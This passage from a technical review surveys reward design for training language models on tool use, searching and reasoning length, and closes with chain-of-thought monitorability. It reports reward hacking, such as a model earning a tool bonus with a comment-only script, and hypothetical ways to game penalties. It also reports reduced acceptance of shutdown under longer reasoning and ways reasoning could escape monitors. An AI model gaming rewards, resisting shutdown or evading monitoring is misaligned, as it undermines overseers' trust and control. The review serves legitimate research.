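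The formula doesn't reward using code in itself. In the mixed group, a correct response with no code keeps its advantage of 1, while a response that first calls Python at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens gets less. In principle this could teach a model to skip code if it hasn't used any early in the response.

### What earlier calls changed

After ASPO, the model used code earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, with 16 responses per problem, the first call came after about 1,000 tokens on average, down from about 4,000, and the number of code rounds per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Nearly every response contained code. On the last problem of the set, the ordinary model wrote no code in 4 of its 16 responses and made a median of two calls. After ASPO, all 16 responses used code, the median was 13 calls, and a quarter made more than 20.

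Accuracy did not measurably change. Training stayed stable under both a mild setting and a stronger one (δ = −2.5, k = 0.9), and Lin and Xu found no trivial code in the many samples they read. So ASPO seems to be a safe way to change a model's behaviour, but this experiment gives no evidence that the change was worth making.

They had hoped that writing code early would lead to new ways of solving problems. Average accuracy on 30 problems could easily miss a gain of a point or two. Pass@k would be a better measure, because a new strategy might at first solve only a few extra problems, each once in many attempts. Until someone finds such a gain, the extra calls are mainly a drawback because they slow down training.

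Running code earlier can save tokens, though. In *CoRT*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) changed the timing with examples instead of a reward. They noticed that reasoning models often work through calculations in text before using Python, then recheck Python's arithmetic in text. They inserted short hints at those points in 30 worked solutions, such as a remark that the calculation looks tedious and Python could simplify it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these solutions, and then on its own correct solutions that avoided both habits.

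That model averaged 81.3% over five mathematics benchmarks. A model whose examples contained only a general hint to use Python averaged 81.8% but used far more text. The targeted hints saved 40–50% of the tokens on AIME 2024, though some of that saving must come from dropping the manual rechecks rather than from earlier code. As in Lin and Xu's result, changing how the model worked left its accuracy about the same.

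### Paying for every successful call

A bonus for each call is simpler than a timing term but easier to exploit. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images by writing Python that crops, measures or marks the images. One reward they tested, taken from an earlier system, DeepEyes, gives a bonus for successful tool calls when the final answer is right.

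In one rollout, the model gave the correct answer, 5, and a code block containing only a comment that began "No code needed for this task". The training log shows a tool success rate of 100%. A comment can't cause an error, so the program counted it as a successful call. Requiring some output wouldn't help much, since the model could print the number 5.

Song and colleagues compared several rewards, with these averages over seven benchmarks:

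| Reward | Accuracy | Turns per question | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 66.8% | 1.42 | 97% |
| With a bonus for successful calls | 65.6% | 2.26 | 97% |
| With a bonus that depends on difficulty | 67.5% | 1.38 | 91% |
| With that bonus and a penalty for failed code | 68.1% | 1.35 | 99% |

Rewarding successful tool calls raised the number of turns by about 60% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The best design beat the plain reward by only 1.3 points, so the case for rewarding tool calls at all is weak.

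The bonus in that design is

w × d × (successful calls / all calls)

where w is 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one. The factor d depends on the share m of the group's rollouts that are correct:

d = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(0.5 − m))) − 0.2

It is 0.68 when no rollout is correct, 0.30 when half are, and −0.08 when all are. With eight rollouts, it is negative only when seven or eight are correct. Because the bonus uses the share of calls that succeed, a second successful call earns nothing extra. When Song and colleagues left out the 0.2, tool use kept rising during training but accuracy barely improved.

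The design doesn't fully close the loophole. A script containing only a comment still counts as a success, and it earns the most on the hardest problems. If all eight rollouts are wrong and four contain such a script, those four earn 0.34 each, while the other four make no call and get no bonus. Because the bonus is part of the reward, normalisation gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. When all eight are correct, the signs reverse, and training discourages the answers that used a tool. Song and colleagues don't report either problem in their final model. Its 34,000 initial examples of genuine tool use may have helped.

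### Penalising code that fails

The penalty in the last row of the table subtracts 0.5 from the reward for any turn whose code fails. It applies to that turn's tokens, and a fifth of it carries back to the previous turn. Removing the penalty cut the share of code that ran successfully from 99% to 91%. However, the penalty doesn't discourage empty scripts, because they never fail.

Li and colleagues used a more lenient penalty when they trained 1.5-billion-parameter versions of their models. The small penalty, ω, applies only if every piece of code in a response fails, so the model can make a mistake and repair it without penalty. With ω = 0.1, the best accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.9% to 43.1% for the model trained with the general hint, and from 38.3% to 41.0% for the one trained with targeted hints. With ω = 0.5, performance got worse. ToRL's penalty for failed code, also 0.5, hadn't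 helped either.

The larger penalty might hurt because it can discourage correct solutions. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose seven of eight answers are right, and one of those seven contains only failed code. With ω = 0.1, that answer scores 0.90, above the group average of 0.86, so training still reinforces it. With ω = 0.5, it scores 0.50, below the average of 0.81, so training discourages it.

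If all eight answers are right and one has failed code, normalisation cancels the size of ω, so that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 with either value. A model can also avoid the penalty by never running code, so the share of responses with code is worth tracking alongside the failure rate.

### Rewarding the right tool for the task

When a model has several tools, the reward can depend on which one it picks. In *AutoTIR*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search engine and a code interpreter. Their reward is 0.9 times a score for the answer plus 0.1 times a score for the choice of tool. On mathematics problems, running code scores +1 and searching scores −1, even if the answer is right. On questions that need outside knowledge, these scores are reversed. For general instructions, the model gets +1 whatever it does.

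A correct answer counts for more in the reward than the choice of tool. On a mathematics problem, a correct answer earns 1.0 with code and 0.8 with a search, while a wrong answer in the proper format earns 0.19 with code. Removing the penalty for the wrong tool lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 62.6% to 58.2% but barely changed it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents.

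This approach relies on the developer knowing which tool suits which task, and one of the experiments gives reason to doubt that developers always do. Wei and colleagues forced the model to use tools on four kinds of general instruction where they expected code to help, such as controlling the length of a reply or how often a letter appears. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 51.0% to 44.4%, which is surprising because counting letters looks like an ideal job for a program. The rule for mathematics rests on a similar assumption and would penalise a model for looking up a theorem it needed.

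Training a model to use tools can also damage its other abilities. The original model scored 67.7% on IFEval. The full method lowered this score by about 17 points, and removing instruction-following examples from the training data lowered it to 13.1%.

### Charging for calls

The opposite approach is to penalise tool calls. OTC, short for optimal tool calls, does this on every problem. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes the penalty as aiming to remove redundant calls without losing correct answers. The target for each problem is the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout in the group. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that this target drifts as the model changes. One lucky guess could also set the target to zero for a problem that needs a program.

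*AdaTIR* criticises OTC for charging the same on easy and hard problems, since a penalty large enough to stop needless calls on easy problems can also stop useful ones on hard problems. It therefore charges only for correct rollouts on problems it classes as simple. With N calls and a limit of four, the cost is proportional to

sin(πN/8)

This comes to 0.38 for one call, 0.71 for two, 0.92 for three and 1 for four. The first call adds the largest penalty, so the strongest incentive is to avoid tools altogether.

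The method defines "simple" broadly. It samples 16 rollouts per problem and penalises tool calls unless more than about four fifths of the rollouts fail, so a problem that the model gets wrong in 12 of 16 attempts counts as simple. "Difficulty-aware" means that the hardest problems are exempt, and the penalty doesn't rise gradually as problems get easier.

Like ASPO, the method adds its term to the advantage and clips that term in proportion to the advantage for correctness. But it also adds a small constant, η, to the clipping limits, so the term isn't clipped to zero when every rollout in a group is correct, which is when a developer would most want to discourage needless calls. As a result, a correct rollout with more calls than average can get a slightly negative advantage, which the clipping was meant to prevent.

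The method's results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compare well with plain GRPO:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, GRPO → *AdaTIR* | Calls per problem, GRPO → *AdaTIR* |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% → 37.1% | 2.02 → 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1% → 27.3% | 2.01 → 1.57 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% → 72.3% | 1.44 → 1.02 |
| GSM8K | 91.0% → 92.8% | 0.83 → 0.02 |

On the easy problems of GSM8K, the model almost stopped calling Python and became slightly more accurate. When the researchers blocked tool calls, it still beat the GRPO model by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so it had learned to do more of the reasoning in prose. Unnecessary calls can also lead to mistakes. In one example, the GRPO model got an error from a symbolic solver, tried an irrelevant brute-force search and gave a wrong answer to a problem that a few lines of algebra would solve.

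On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, putting the same cost into the reward led to collapse around step 1,100. That version made 0.27 calls per problem on AIME 2025 and solved 20.0%, while the clipped version made 0.70 calls and solved 26.7%. The accuracy gap is two problems out of 30. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes a similar risk that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

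The direct comparison between OTC and *AdaTIR* doesn't show which kind of penalty works better, because OTC's model could make three calls and *AdaTIR*'s only one. OTC halved the number of calls on AIME 2024 and 2025 but solved one fewer problem on each. *AdaTIR* cut calls by 44% and 30%, respectively, and solved no fewer problems on either.

### Search agents and the decision to stop

Tool calls fell much less when *AdaTIR* trained a model to use a search engine, from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. A model can often do a calculation by reasoning instead of calling a tool, but it has to look up facts it never learned. For a search agent, the harder decision is when to stop searching.

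*KARL*, a March 2026 report from Databricks, studies this on GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model that the researchers trained to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. They selected 87 questions for which the model had found every document it needed, both before training and after each of two rounds of training. Searches fell from 91 to 52 after the first round and to 32 after the second, while accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then to 71%.

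Most of the searches came after the model already had all the documents. In rollouts that ended in a wrong answer, these late searches fell from 134 to 57 on average. The outcome reward seems to have been enough to reduce this waste without a penalty per search. One likely reason is the 200-step limit, since a rollout that searches until it runs out of steps has no answer to reward.

The trained model still sometimes kept searching after it had found the answer. In one case, it found the right answer at step 7 and then ran more than ten further searches. Some of these may have been sensible checks of the question's remaining conditions, so a reward that penalised every search after the first correct document would also discourage verification.

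Training also led the model to answer on partial evidence. On a question with five conditions, the original model spent all 200 steps trying to confirm every condition and never answered. The trained model answered once it had confirmed most of them, after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. If giving no answer earns nothing, the break-even confidence is zero, so an outcome reward gives the model no reason to withhold an unverified answer. Under that reward, it should check the last condition only if the check is likely to change its answer.

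In another rollout, the model's decision to stop was less defensible. The question needed some arithmetic on sports statistics, and the model had retrieved documents containing the numbers. It kept searching for a ready-made total, then gave up after 13 searches without answering. More rollouts fell into the "Giving Up Early" category after training, and the report suggests that the model may have learned a false association between short searches and right answers.

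Training made the model quicker to stop searching, but it also made its searches more productive. On one long question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps and the original model ran out of steps at 200, while the trained model found the answer at step 155. The trained model also retrieved 37% more distinct documents over the same number of searches. Counting searches alone wouldn't show this, so it makes sense to also track how many searches return something new and how often the model stops before it has the documents it needs.

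### Rewarding another search after a failure

A developer can also pay a search agent directly for trying again. *ReZero* (2025) does this with a reward that *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives as

1 + γ + γ² + …

with one term for each retry. If γ is 0.5, one retry earns 1, two earn 1.5 and three earn 1.75, and the total never reaches 2. The diminishing payments limit how much a model can gain from endless searching. In the survey's version, though, the only condition is that the output has a valid format. The model would get the first and largest payment for repeating a search that had already worked.

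Accuracy peaked at 46.88% with the retry reward, compared with 25.00% for a model trained without it. Both models then got worse and eventually fell to 0%. Because the baseline also collapsed, the retry reward can't be the only cause, but the peaks of two unstable runs are weak evidence of a lasting gain. The researchers also added noise to the search results during training, which probably made retries more useful than they would be with a reliable search engine.

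Rewarding an agent for what its searches find would be harder to exploit than rewarding the searches themselves. *QREF* (2026) trains a separate model to rewrite an agent's search queries. It runs both the original and the rewritten queries and checks which of the expected people, places or things each set of results contains. The reward depends on how the rewriting changed that coverage, so a rewritten query that finds only what the original found is not an improvement.

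But rewarding good search results doesn't always lead to better answers. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) added a reward for the results of intermediate searches when training Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. The more weight this reward had, the worse the model's final performance was. The study concludes that rewarding the answer was enough to teach the model to write good queries. The two findings may be compatible because *QREF*'s model only rewrites queries, while this study's model also has to reason and answer.

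Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T2PO*, address unproductive repetition without adding a reward for the model to collect. They link training collapse in agents to turns that repeat failed actions, which fill the rollouts with noise. Their method measures the model's average uncertainty over the tokens of each turn. If the average has barely changed since the previous turn, the method discards the new turn and has the model generate it again, up to a fixed number of times. This test for repetition is indirect. Two routine searches could each find something useful but show the same level of uncertainty, and the method would discard the second.

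## Keeping the model from reasoning too long

Rewards for deliberation are designed for models that stop too soon. Reasoning models often reason for too long, and then such a reward wastes computation and can lower accuracy. The usual remedy is a length penalty, but one that is too strong brings back the hasty answers that a deliberation reward is meant to prevent.

### How much reasoning is wasted

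Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured overthinking in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain of thought roughly every 256 tokens, sampled 16 answers at each cut, and found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that cut, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.0 points lower than at that cut.

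The 9-point drop is probably an overestimate, because the method picks the best cut in hindsight from noisy measurements. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 33 cuts. With 16 samples per cut, the highest measured accuracy will be about 75% by luck alone, which looks like a 25-point drop. This problem affects the figure for wasted tokens less, because if accuracy never changes, all the thinking is wasted.

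How many tokens are wasted and how much accuracy is lost vary by task. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the best point, but the measured loss of accuracy was only 1.8 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the figures were 61.4% and 17.0 points, though noise inflates the measured loss most when a model is right about half the time.

Sometimes a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. Harry and Sam split 100 feet of fence, Harry gets 60 feet more than Sam, and the model is asked how much is "left over for Sam". It calculated the expected answer, 20 feet, but then spent thousands of tokens reconsidering the odd wording and finally answered 0, because no fence was left over.

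### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and then has to answer how many fruits it has, which is always 2.

To vary reasoning length, the researchers either asked the model for a given amount of reasoning or sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% with longer reasoning under both methods when the distraction was numerical. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, but only in the ranked answers. This larger drop is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because confusion can also make an answer longer.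 OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable when the researchers set its reasoning effort.

Other tasks show how the extra reasoning goes wrong. When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades, more reasoning shifted its attention from study hours, the best predictor, to sleep and stress. Giving it worked examples largely fixed this. When a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, models tried to apply the paradox's complicated solution. Adding irrelevant puzzles to the prompt made o3 more accurate, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

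Longer reasoning also changed some answers about safety. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Most other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K. Their models also date from 2025. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking method on other benchmarks. Longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark when the prompt contained misleading material. When it didn't, longer answers did better on two of the four benchmarks, including one that requires using tools to serve retail customers.

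Extra reasoning still helps on many tasks. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 law-school admission questions with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy from 95.5% to 98.8%. The model answered 38 questions correctly only with thinking and 3 only without it. By contrast, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2026) found that GPT-5 and the o-series gained nothing from higher effort settings on basic mathematics. It also found that a tight token limit reduced some models' accuracy by up to 36%, so cutting reasoning indiscriminately is risky even on easy problems.

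Thinking can also make a model too willing to give answers that its evidence doesn't justify. In *UtilityBench* (2026), turning on thinking made four models more accurate on the answerable questions, but they also answered more of the questions they should have declined.

### How a length penalty works

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a simple penalty. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, and a correct one earns

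1 − α × σ((length − mean) / std)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the mean and standard deviation cover the correct answers to the same problem. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. One standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, and one standard deviation longer earns 0.85. Keeping α below 1 ensures that every correct answer earns more than any wrong one. Comparing lengths within each problem avoids penalising hard problems just because they need more tokens.

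After only 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, with similar accuracy. It used 30% fewer on MATH, where accuracy fell by 1%, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose slightly. The model shortened its reasoning most on the easiest problems, as intended.

The same formula can also reward reasoning that is too brief. Suppose thorough reasoning is right 80% of the time and is one standard deviation longer than average, while brief reasoning is one standard deviation shorter. With α = 0.2, thorough reasoning earns 0.8 × 0.854 ≈ 0.68 on average. Brief reasoning earns more than that if it is right at least 73% of the time, so the formula can favour it even when it is up to 7 percentage points less accurate. The formula also sets no minimum length, so as the model shortens its answers and the average falls, the penalty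 favours still shorter ones.

The training algorithm also matters, because GRPO magnifies small differences in length, as it did the timing bonus. Arora and Zanette instead subtract the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight rollouts are correct, four short and four long, the short ones get an advantage of only about +0.05 and the long ones about −0.05.

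### Training runs that collapsed

Dai and colleagues applied this penalty to Qwen3-8B using GRPO, with α = 0.2. Accuracy began to fall after 40 steps.

| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.4% | 93.4% | 74.1% | 15,326 |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 95.4% | 94.2% | 71.9% | 9,266 |
| Length penalty, after the collapse | 94.6% | 86.0% | 32.1% | 2,037 |
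| Penalty on the easiest problems only | 95.5% | 96.0% | 74.4% | 8,714 |

The model lost less than a point of accuracy on GSM8K but more than half of its accuracy on AIME, so a developer who tested only on GSM8K would hardly have noticed the collapse. The results before the collapse also show that stopping early can avoid most of the damage.

The method in the last row, GRPO-λ, applies the penalty only to the 20% of problems in each batch that the model solves most reliably, and uses a plain outcome reward for the rest. GRPO magnifies small differences most on the problems where this method keeps the penalty, so that effect can't fully explain the collapse. Much of the collapse seems to have come from shortening the reasoning on harder problems.

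*PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse after about 150 steps in one of its baselines. The paper calls that baseline's penalty a cosine reward, but the formula is a sigmoid like Arora and Zanette's, and it seems to apply to wrong answers too. If so, when all eight rollouts are wrong, the shortest gets the highest advantage. Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward does the opposite and penalises short wrong answers the most.

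PACE reduces the penalty on problems with a low success rate. The penalty's weight is 1 − cos(πρ/2), where ρ is the share of correct rollouts. It is 0 when every rollout fails, 0.29 when half succeed and 1 when all do. For the first 100 training steps, PACE also takes the opening of each rollout from the original model, so that the penalty can't remove the early reasoning steps. This opening starts at 512 tokens and gradually shrinks. Without either safeguard, accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 96% on the easiest level to 7% on the hardest.

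With both, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model used 55.7% fewer tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. A longer protected opening of 1,024 tokens lowered accuracy, because it already contained the answers to some short problems and the model learned to skip the reasoning.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, tested how problem difficulty affects training on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Correct answers under 4,000 tokens earned a reward of 1, and all other answers earned 0. Training only on problems that the model solved at most half the time made its response length collapse and lowered its accuracy. Training only on easier problems was stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 matched that of a model trained on the full set.

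Wrong answers also need to stay in the comparison. When Wu and colleagues excluded them from the update, training only rewarded short correct answers over long correct ones, so the model learned to favour short answers and had almost stopped reasoning after about 400 training steps. A developer who penalises length only in correct answers should therefore still give wrong answers a reward of 0 and keep them in the comparison.

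### Penalising length only when the model is doing well

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, propose Short-RL, which restricts when a length penalty applies. They started from the reward that Moonshot AI published for its model Kimi k1.5 in 2025. For each problem, that reward computes

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives λ, and a wrong one receives λ only when λ is negative. The shortest wrong answer gets no penalty and the longest gets a penalty of 0.5, which encourages the model to keep wrong answers short. Moonshot added this reward late in training because using it early could do harm. When Yuan and colleagues used it from the start on logic puzzles, responses soon became very short and accuracy became unstable.

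Short-RL adds three conditions:

- Only correct answers receive the length term, and only correct answers determine the shortest and longest lengths.
- Answers within a set distance of the shortest correct one, such as 200 tokens, all receive 0.5.
- The term switches off whenever the batch's accuracy falls more than a set amount below the best so far, such as 5 points.

The model can therefore learn to solve the problems before shortening its answers, and it doesn't have to produce the shortest solution. Setting the tolerance to zero gave the shortest responses but lowered accuracy.

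The reward drops abruptly at the edge of the tolerance, though. If the shortest correct answer has 1,000 tokens and the longest has 1,201, the longest receives −0.5, while an answer of 1,200 tokens receives +0.5. A penalty that started at zero at the edge of the tolerance would avoid this one-point drop for a single extra token.

### Adjusting the penalty toward a target length

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, let the strength of the penalty change during training. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, minus

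λ × max(0, length / target − 1)

with the result limited to the range from −1 to +1. After each step, λ rises if the average response is longer than the target and falls if it is shorter. With a target of 4,000 tokens and λ = 0.1, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns 0.8. A wrong answer already has the lowest possible reward, so its length makes no difference. LEASH therefore penalises only correct answers in practice, and it gives no bonus for being shorter than the target.

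The table compares Short-RL with ordinary reinforcement learning, and LEASH with the model before this training. Accuracy is an average over several benchmarks.

| Method and setting | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short-RL, logic puzzles | 79% → 93% | 2,632 → 535 |
| Short-RL, DeepScaleR mathematics | 47.2% → 48.0% | 3,072 → 1,700 |
| Short-RL, Open-Reasoner-Zero mathematics | 43.0% → 42.9% | 840 → 670 |
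| Short-RL, SimpleRL-Reason mathematics | 42.2% → 43.9% | 791 → 620 |
| LEASH, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, target 4,000 | 33.1% → 33.9% | 15,727 → 5,873 |
| LEASH, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, target 12,000 | 75.5% → 74.6% | 19,553 → 14,428 |
| LEASH, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, target 8,000 | 75.5% → 70.1% | 19,553 → 12,042 |

Short-RL gained 14 points on logic puzzles but made no similar gain in mathematics. It shortens responses more consistently than it improves accuracy. Because it does so during the main training run, training also takes less compute. In the DeepScaleR setting, responses were 33% shorter on average over the whole run.

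The LEASH results suggest that adjusting the penalty can't make up for a badly chosen target length. The smaller model used 63% fewer tokens and became slightly more accurate, but the stronger Qwen3 model lost 5.5 points of accuracy while using 38% fewer tokens. At that target, a constant penalty did about as well, with 69.9% accuracy and almost the same number of tokens. With a target of 12,000 tokens, the adjustable penalty gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than a constant one. Developers should therefore test several targets before relying on automatic adjustment.

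### Penalising the change of mind

A penalty on total length is the same for useful and harmful corrections of the same length. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DASH, a method that finds each point in a chain of thought where the model states an answer, compares that answer with the correct one, and gives separate advantages to the segments between answers.

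Suppose a rollout states a wrong answer, corrects it, and then changes back to a wrong one. If GRPO would give every token an advantage of −0.58, DASH gives +0.58 to the segment that leads to the right answer. The segment that leads away from it starts at −0.58, and the penalty can grow to three times that. Text before the first stated answer gets a small positive advantage. The model gets less credit each time it repeats a right answer, so it can't keep getting full credit for confirming it.

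Lee and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised the average from 58.1% to 59.5%. Plain GRPO averaged 57.0%, and GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers averaged 56.9%. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised accuracy by 3.1 points on AIME 2024 but lowered it by 2.8 on AIME 2025. Adding DASH to GRPO also improved the average on two other models, by 1.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo and 4.1 on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

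Lee and colleagues describe DASH's correct responses as "reasoning longer but more productively" than GRPO's, with about twice as many contradictions that the model noticed and resolved, so saving tokens isn't the main reason to use it. DASH suits a model that reaches right answers and then abandons them, while Short-RL and LEASH are for one that simply writes too much.

DASH could also make hasty answers worse. If a rollout states only one answer and that answer is wrong, DASH does not penalise the reasoning before it. A model could avoid most penalties by withholding its answer until the end, or by guessing once and stopping. Tracking the number of answers per response would reveal withholding, and tracking the length of responses with wrong answers would help reveal early guessing.

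### Testing for both errors at once

A test of hard problems alone can miss wasted reasoning, and a test of easy ones can miss a collapse, as GSM8K did for Qwen3-8B. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, combine the two. The easy part contains 1,460 questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a metre-long rod. A correct answer with n thinking tokens scores 1 − n/1,000, or zero beyond 1,000 tokens. The hard part contains 610 puzzles and competition problems and scores accuracy alone, with no penalty for length. The overall score is

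2 × easy × hard / (easy + hard)

which stays low if either part is low. The October 2025 version of the benchmark tested 33 models, including these:

| Model | Easy part | Hard part | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

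Qwen3-235B answered 98.3% of the easy questions correctly with thinking on, but it lost most of its score because it used an average of 1,632 thinking tokens. The contrast between the two modes comes partly from how the researchers selected the questions. They kept an easy question only if a model without thinking got it right in all eight attempts. They kept a hard task only if a small thinking model beat a much larger one without thinking by more than 10 points. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing versions of one model than for estimating how common each error is in ordinary use.

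That makes it a good check on length penalties. Aggarwal and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a method for shortening its reasoning, and five lost accuracy on the hard part. L1, which trains a model to follow a length limit, cut Qwen3-8B's tokens on easy questions by 45% but lowered its hard-part accuracy from 47.7% to 34.6%. The exception was AdaptThink, which trains a model to choose whether to think. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut tokens on easy questions by 82% and raised hard-part accuracy by 1.8 points. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their tokens on easy questions by 23% without reducing accuracy on those questions, but lowered hard-part accuracy by 1.1 points.

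The token limit at test time can also change which penalty looks best. Wu and colleagues found that Kimi's penalty did best when the model had only 2,000 tokens to answer, but harmed accuracy at 32,000. A developer should test a model trained to reason briefly at both small and large limits, because it may no longer benefit from extra tokens.

### Effort settings

Some developers let users choose how much a model reasons. When Gema and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's o-series had low, medium and high settings, and Claude models accepted a token budget. SitePoint, a website for software developers, reports that Claude Opus 5 came close to the best accuracy on the coding benchmark FrontierCode v1.1 at medium effort, using about 1.5 times the baseline computation, compared with about 3 times at high effort. These figures help users choose a setting, but they don't show which reward led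 the model to vary the length of its reasoning, or whether training penalised length. Moonshot's published formula for Kimi k1.5 is more useful for designing a reward, because others can reproduce it and find where it fails.

Even with better training, an effort setting is limited because the user chooses it before the model starts, while the best stopping point differs between attempts at the same question. Guan and colleagues calculated how few tokens would match the accuracy of full reasoning if someone could choose perfectly in hindsight. Choosing only whether to think on each question would take 71.4% of the usual tokens, choosing the best token limit for each question 35.0%, and choosing the best stopping point for each attempt 14.2%. No real method can choose this well, and the calculation benefits from the same lucky measurements as the 9-point drop. But the gap suggests that a model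 has more to gain from learning to recognise when it has finished than from following a limit set in advance.

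## Effects on how well overseers can read the model's reasoning

A reward that changes how a model reasons also changes what people can learn by reading its chain of thought, which developers increasingly use for oversight. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it is typical for one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, so that the monitor can stop an agent before it causes harm.

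Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a report that AISI published in May 2026. In a summary of the report, Taylor (2026) describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal that monitors currently have, but one under significant pressure. Monitoring only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which is enough when a harmful action is obviously incriminating but not in general.

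A monitor needs a chain of thought to be monitorable, meaning that a reader can detect misbehaviour from the text. This differs from faithfulness, the degree to which the chain reflects what determined the answer. Suppose a coding model writes that it will return the expected test outputs directly, then gives a false reason for doing so. The chain is partly unfaithful, but any monitor would catch the cheating. A model that reasoned in a private shorthand could be perfectly faithful but impossible to monitor.

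### Why deliberation might help

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, argues that language models can do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only by writing it out, so if a problem is hard enough, the text has to contain the work. When a model skips its reasoning, as the Countdown model did, a monitor has only an equation to read. A prematurely confident model writes much more, but the text has little influence on its answer. A reward that makes the answer depend on the text should help in both cases.

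Gai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training it with progressive confidence shaping, their reward for reaching the answer gradually. They added a misleading hint to each mathematics problem, such as a wrong answer attributed to an authority figure, and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

| Benchmark | Plain GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15.2% | 22.2% |
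| GSM-Hard | 5.4% | 8.2% |

Both rates rose but remain low. Even after shaping, more than three quarters of the chains on AIME and more than nine tenths on GSM-Hard never acknowledged the hint. The model was not necessarily concealing the hint's influence in all of these cases, because the test also counts responses in which it ignored the hint and solved the problem properly.

The detector is also crude, because it searches the text for patterns such as "professor", "restricted data" or "expected answer" and flags a sample on a single match. Copying out a hint that takes the form of an equation also counts, even without any mention of where the equation came from. Gai and colleagues inspected 50 flagged samples by hand and found that over 95% were correct, but checking flagged samples can't reveal acknowledgements that the patterns missed. The result is therefore modest evidence that the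 model's reasoning mentions outside influences more often, and weaker evidence that it became more faithful.

OpenAI researchers studied the effect of reasoning length more broadly in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). In some tests, they changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor had to judge whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify how the model had solved the problem or predict some property of the output. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the scale of the leading models at that time. A smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, although it used more computation overall.

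The finding about length is encouraging, but it comes from asking models to reason for longer, not from rewarding them for doing so. A model that has learned to write more to earn a length reward may produce quite different reasoning from one that uses more tokens because the problem needs them.

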